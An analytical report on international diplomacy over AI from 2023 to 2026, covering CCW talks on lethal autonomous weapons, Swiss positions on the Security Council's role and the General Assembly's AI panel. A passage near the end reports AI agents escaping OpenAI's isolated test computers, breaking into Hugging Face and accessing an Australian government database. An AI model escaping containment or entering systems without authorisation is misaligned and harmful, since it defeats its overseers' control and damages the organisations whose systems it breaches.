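Switzerland preferred the CCW as a forum because its group of government experts had built up expertise over ten years. However, the CCW's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003, as Løvold noted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

In 2023 the members told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By September 2025, 42 countries considered the experts' draft good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

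The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition "workable and principled". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari was less satisfied with the final wording because the experts had dropped the requirement that the components be "functionally integrated". On a literal reading, a sensor or an analysis program that could feed data to a weapon might count as part of it and need an Article 36 review. That would settle the question about the army's targeting software, but Sari doubted whether the experts had intended that reading.

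On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair a committee at the CCW's review conference in November, had already proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028.

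The conference met in Geneva under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The planned protocol first became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, which Baeriswyl had asked for in the same words three years earlier.

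The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward", in a press release that Ziegler quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Switzerland had chaired the conference and had reason to present it as a success, but the outcome is progress, because the experts' task was previously to formulate elements of an instrument and is now to draw up the instrument itself. It is still much less than most states wanted, and it leaves Guterres's deadline of 2026 out of reach. The members may still adopt the finished text as a binding protocol, but any member, including Russia and the United States, can block it.

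## What the Security Council should do, and who should set the rules

Baeriswyl said that the Security Council should spot threats from AI early and encourage its responsible use, and that the General Assembly should set the rules.

Suppose an armed group uses AI to fake a video of a UN commander ordering an attack on a village, and a crowd then storms the mission's base. Under the Swiss plan, the Council would ideally have foreseen such fakes and told the mission to prepare for them, and it could also sanction the group's leaders. But whether companies everywhere must label AI-generated videos would be a question for the General Assembly, because such a rule would affect every country and mostly concern people far from any war.

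Baeriswyl did not explain why she preferred this division, but Switzerland's position as a small elected member may have been a reason. Switzerland always has a vote in the General Assembly, while its seat on the Council was temporary. The Council can bind all UN members, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. If the Council made rules for AI, Switzerland would soon have to obey rules it had no vote on, while the United States and China, which lead in developing AI, could block any rule they disliked. The Council has made law in this way before. In 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, its resolution 1373 required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Switzerland may also have been thinking of Geneva, where much of the UN's work on technology and weapons takes place.

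The Swiss plan leaves the law to the General Assembly, where every state has a say. The drawback is that the Assembly can usually only recommend, and it has little power to enforce what it decides.

### How far the Council should go

Russia's representative, Polyanskiy, read out a chatbot's answer, but he made a better argument when he said that specialists should first establish the nature and scale of the risks. He said that the British concept note merely listed technological trends that could apply to any subject. The Council must find a threat to peace or a breach of it before it can use its strongest powers, sanctions and military force. Polyanskiy expected the specialists' work to take years, and pointed out that experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva and a General Assembly working group on digital security had already started. If the Council negotiated on the same subjects, states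 could stall in one forum by pointing to the other. The weakness of this argument is that AI may change faster than the specialists can assess it.

Brazil considered the General Assembly the best place for a structured, long-term discussion of AI because it worried about the effects of the Council's attention. If states discuss AI mainly in a body that deals with wars, they may come to treat a technology for hospitals and farms as a military secret. Ghana argued for involving all UN members on practical grounds, since limiting AI would be difficult without global consensus. A government that had no part in making the rules has less reason to enforce them, and developers could move to its territory.

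Malta wanted the Council to do more. According to the UN Security Council record, its ambassador said the Council must push for strong AI governance, monitor developments closely and address threats in good time. Albania also saw a role for the Council in monitoring and assessing risks. The best argument for their view is that the Council can meet within hours, while the General Assembly needed until August 2025 to settle the terms of a scientific panel on AI.

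The United States and China wanted the Council to keep working on AI, but neither asked it to regulate the technology. The United States welcomed further discussion of when and how to act if governments or others misuse AI to undermine peace. China proposed that the Council study in depth how AI is used in conflicts and how it affects them.

Switzerland, like Malta, wanted the Council to look for threats before they materialised, while Brazil asked it to be ready to respond to incidents. Baeriswyl looked to the General Assembly for the rules, as Brazil did, although Malta wanted the Council itself to press for them. Her position is reasonable, but she did not say whether the Council should wait if it sees a threat coming and the General Assembly has no rule for it.

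### Companies, governments and a new UN body

Baeriswyl wanted companies, governments and others to share a common framework, and said that Clark had made the need for it very clear. Clark had argued that companies must not decide alone and that developing powerful AI should be a shared endeavour. But he warned that companies know much more about their systems than governments do, and that unless governments invest in good tests, they risk regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over their regulators.

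A shared framework could prevent this or make it worse, depending on the role it gives companies. Officials will learn what they need to know if companies have to open their systems to outside testers and governments make the final decisions. But if companies have an equal say, they can use their better knowledge to get weak rules. Baeriswyl did not say which role she had in mind.

Russia wanted states to lead in setting the rules. Polyanskiy said that governments had consistently lagged behind companies in regulating digital technology, and that companies' own codes should comply with the laws of the countries where they operate. An advantage of this approach is that national courts can already enforce those laws. But one country's courts can do little about a system run from another country, and Guterres had just told the Council that AI tools can move around the world while leaving very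 little trace.

Partly for this reason, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity. He named three models that differ greatly in strength: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. Zeng made a smaller proposal, a Council working group on AI. He expected experts to work more flexibly than diplomats and to agree more easily on scientific and technical points.

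Baeriswyl took up neither idea. A working group under the Council would have fitted badly with her wish to follow the General Assembly, and she may not have wanted to commit Switzerland to an agency before the Assembly had discussed one.

Switzerland had helped to start a UN body on technology before. The United Arab Emirates reminded the Council that, five years earlier, the two countries had proposed that Guterres set up a group to consider the threats and opportunities of AI. He then created the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, co-chaired. The panel could only make recommendations, but it was closer to Baeriswyl's common framework than an inspectorate would be, because it included both business people and officials.

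### What Switzerland did next

Switzerland had seventeen months left on the Council after Baeriswyl's speech. In May 2024 it held an Arria-formula meeting to show in practice how AI can help carry out the Council's decisions, especially in peace operations.

Switzerland's main achievement came during its Council presidency that October. On 21 October, the Council held a briefing on scientific developments ranging from AI to neurotechnology, which includes devices that read or influence the brain (Mishra, *The promise and peril of runaway technological advances*, 2024). Britain told the other members it agreed that the Council must stay ahead of emerging threats (Woodward, *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves as a...*). The same day, the Council adopted a presidential statement that Switzerland had written, in which members committed to considering scientific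 advances more systematically, particularly their effects on peace and security (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025).

This is the closest the Council has come to accepting Baeriswyl's view that it should monitor AI. All fifteen members had to agree to the text, including Russia, which had doubted a year earlier that the Council should discuss AI. The statement was about science in general, which probably made agreement easier.

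Thomas Gürber of the Swiss foreign ministry spoke at the Council's second formal meeting on AI, in December 2024. Switzerland's *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2024) makes two demands that go beyond Baeriswyl's. Gürber wanted the Council to contribute to work elsewhere by stating its own view on inclusive AI governance. In 2023 Switzerland had proposed that the General Assembly guide the Council, but not that the Council offer guidance in return. He also wanted the Council to promote measures that keep AI systems safe from development through use. Both demands brought Switzerland closer to Malta's position. Unlike Baeriswyl, Gürber added that some of the countries leading AI development sat on the Council and had a particular responsibility.

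When South Korea held an open debate in September 2025, Switzerland was no longer a Council member and spoke as a guest. It called coordinated action by the UN and the Council urgent, but said the Council's discussions should build on other UN work "without duplicating" it (Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations, *Déclaration de la Suisse*, 2025). That is closer to Baeriswyl's original position, and to the Russian and Brazilian concern about parallel talks. Switzerland also had less reason to want a strong Council after leaving it.

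In all three speeches, Switzerland held that existing law applies to AI, that the Council should look ahead, and that the wider UN membership should have a large part in governing AI. In 2025 it added a demand for transparency, arguing that nobody can regulate a technology without understanding it. It cited as an example Apertus, an open Swiss language model whose training data are about 40 per cent non-English. It also recommended the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it had helped bring about, as a model for binding standards.

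### The General Assembly's panel and dialogue

The UN has not created the agency that Guterres welcomed in 2023. In the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he recalled his proposal and said that an advisory body had since drawn up a plan. He added that in September 2024 world leaders had adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

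The General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel reports every year to the dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York. In March 2026 Guterres told the panel that it was in "a race against time", according to UN News' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026). The United Nations presented the panel's preliminary report shortly before the first dialogue, which it had scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva.

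The panel resembles only one of Guterres's three models, the one for climate research. It can tell governments what is known about AI, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or set a standard. The dialogue gives every state a place to talk. Neither is the kind of legal framework that Baeriswyl expected to guide the Council. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that many of the international talks in 2025 were still exploratory, with states trying to agree on terms and identify their main concerns.

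### What the Council has done

The Council has talked about AI much more since 2023, but members still disagree about the Council's role. Before the September 2025 debate, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some members wanted the Council to keep up with technology in order to prevent threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. At an Arria-formula meeting that April, one member had suggested a compromise in which the whole Council would review new technologies from time to time, as some of its committees already do.

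On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and peace. They promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's work, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributed the careful wording to disagreement among states about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. Only four of the Council's fifteen members backed even this cautious text, which suggests that all fifteen could have agreed on very little.

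The subject became more urgent in July 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from the isolated computers where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 23 September the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, called by France, which held the presidency that month. Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

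This does not quite refute Russia's 2023 argument, because a break-in at a company is not a threat to international peace. But agents that enter government systems without anyone ordering them to could cause a dispute between states, particularly if the victim mistakes the intrusion for an attack by a rival. France gave another reason for the Council's involvement, which was that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

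The briefers also discussed the role of companies. Much as Clark had three years earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head their companies, asked for better ways to measure what AI systems can do. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman also wanted a fast system for reporting incidents, and Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio was less willing to trust the companies. He said they admitted catastrophic risks without offering convincing solutions and had chosen to race each other. He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, which would give companies much less say than an equal place in a common framework.

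The governments were no closer to agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Russia wanted each state to decide how humans should control AI, and any international dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The United States and China did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents, but outside the UN.

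AI has also come up in the Council's other work. On 11 September 2026, members were about to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism after tense talks, partly over new wording on technology, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). UN News also reported that on 24 November they discussed whether efforts to resolve conflicts can keep up with AI and drones.

*Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found that the Council had no regular access to technical advice on AI and no systematic way to use the General Assembly's work. The five permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body, so Zeng's working group has little chance for now. The centre recommended regular briefings on AI and more attention to it in the Council's work on individual countries. Neither needs a new institution.

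Bengio's appearance on 23 September shows how this could work. Bengio, who co-chairs the General Assembly's panel, told the Council what recent incidents had revealed. Baeriswyl had wanted the Assembly's results to inform the Council in much the same way. But he was there because France had invited him, and next month's Council president may choose another subject.
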